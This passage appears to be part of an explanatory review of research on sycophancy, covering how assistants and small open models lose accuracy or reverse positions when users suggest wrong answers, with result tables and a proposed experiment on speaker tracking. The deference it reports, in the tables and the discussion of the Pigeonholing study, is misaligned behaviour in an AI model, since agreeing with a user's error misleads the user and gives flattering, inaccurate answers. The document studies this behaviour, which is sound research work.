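Text prediction could also contribute. In real conversations, people often object because they have noticed a mistake, so an objection is some evidence that the first speaker was wrong. This can't justify following an adviser whose stated accuracy is 50%, but a model might apply the pattern anyway. Repeating the experiment on models that weren't trained with human feedback, as the researchers propose, would help identify the cause.

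### Errors from users and from earlier replies

If assistants defer to people who disagree with them, they may also accept users' mistakes too readily. In June 2026, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared errors suggested by a user with errors in the assistant's earlier replies. They used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for these tests:

| Task | Measure | Error or opposing view in earlier replies | Error or opposing view from the user |
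|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Average fall in accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Spatial mathematics | Average fall in accuracy | 37% | 39% |
| Controversial claims | Answers that reversed the model's usual position | 28% | 18% |

On coding and mathematics, the user's errors did at least as much harm as the assistant's. In Self-Correction Bench, by contrast, assistants usually corrected users. One reason may be that the model always started a new turn in the coding and mathematics tests. In the version with earlier replies, the user repeated the question, so the model could answer it afresh. Much of the blind spot may therefore depend on continuing an unfinished turn.

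The wording is another possible reason. The user in *Pigeonholing* asks for help and adds "I think the correct answer is", which invites agreement more than a bare statement does. The user also suggested the mistake only once, whereas the assistant had made it in five earlier replies in the coding test and two in the mathematics test, and more repetitions generally did more harm.

Nam and colleagues also tested three small open models with a single error from either source, which removes the difference in repetition. Average accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions was:

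| Model | No error | One error in an earlier reply | One error from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 59% | 50% |

All three were less accurate after the user's error. A speaker committed only to their own statements should reject the user's mistake more easily, so commitment can't explain this difference. Deference to the user can explain it, although the wording still differs between the two versions.

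On controversial claims, by contrast, the models changed their position more often to match earlier replies falsely attributed to them than to match the user. Consistency may matter more when a question has no agreed answer. But the opposing view appeared twice in the earlier replies and only once in the user's message, so repetition could also explain the result.

Copying probably explains a good part of the harm. Nam and colleagues planted randomly chosen wrong answers to difficult science questions in the earlier replies of seven small models. After ten repetitions, at least 75% of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. With three wrong options, about a third would match by chance.

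### Named speakers in a plain transcript

A limited search found no experiment that gives a base model a plain transcript and changes which named speaker makes an error. The closest is a test in *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021), which gave pairs of contradictory sentences to DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit conversations. Some pairs had a separator between the sentences to mark a change of speaker. If the model keeps track of what each speaker has said, it should assign the contradiction a lower probability when one speaker says both sentences than when two speakers do.

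DialoGPT's predictions tended in this direction. It had no post-training as an assistant, so this is a small piece of evidence that a model can learn about speakers' commitments from conversations alone. The evidence would be stronger if the test also swapped speakers for sentences that don't contradict each other, because a change of speaker can alter the probability of any sentence.

A model can only predict a speaker's commitments if it tracks who said what, and dialogue models sometimes get this wrong. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) includes a conversation in which one person had snow at the weekend and the other had rain. The model Plato-2, writing as the person who had snow, wrote about enjoying the cold rain. This contradicts the speaker's earlier statement, but it could come from confusing the two speakers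 rather than failing to predict commitment.

A better test could use a transcript of a radio presenter's discussion with two historians, Anna and Ben. Early on, one historian says that the Great Fire broke out in September 1660. The presenter then asks Anna how the city was rebuilt, and the model predicts her reply. Researchers would change only the name beside the line with the wrong date, using Anna's in one version and Ben's in the other.

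If the model is only copying, Anna should repeat 1660 equally often in both versions. If it has inferred a committed speaker, she should correct Ben's date more often than her own. If it has inferred that Anna is unreliable, she should also make more mistakes about the rebuilding after giving the wrong date herself than after Ben gives it. Researchers would again need to count corrections and new errors separately.

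The same transcripts with the right date, 1666, would show whether Anna disagrees with Ben more often than with herself even when there is no mistake to correct. Swapping the names would cancel out anything the model associates with "Anna" or "Ben". Researchers would also need to vary how the discussion is written, in case the model infers that it was written by a journalist who shares the mistake.

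Running the test on a base model and on the assistant made from it would show whether post-training changes the result. It would be best to test both models on the plain transcript first, then with the lines moved into user and assistant turns. If the base model's results differed between Anna's and Ben's errors, post-training couldn't be the cause. If the difference appeared only after the lines were moved, the chat format would be the more likely cause.
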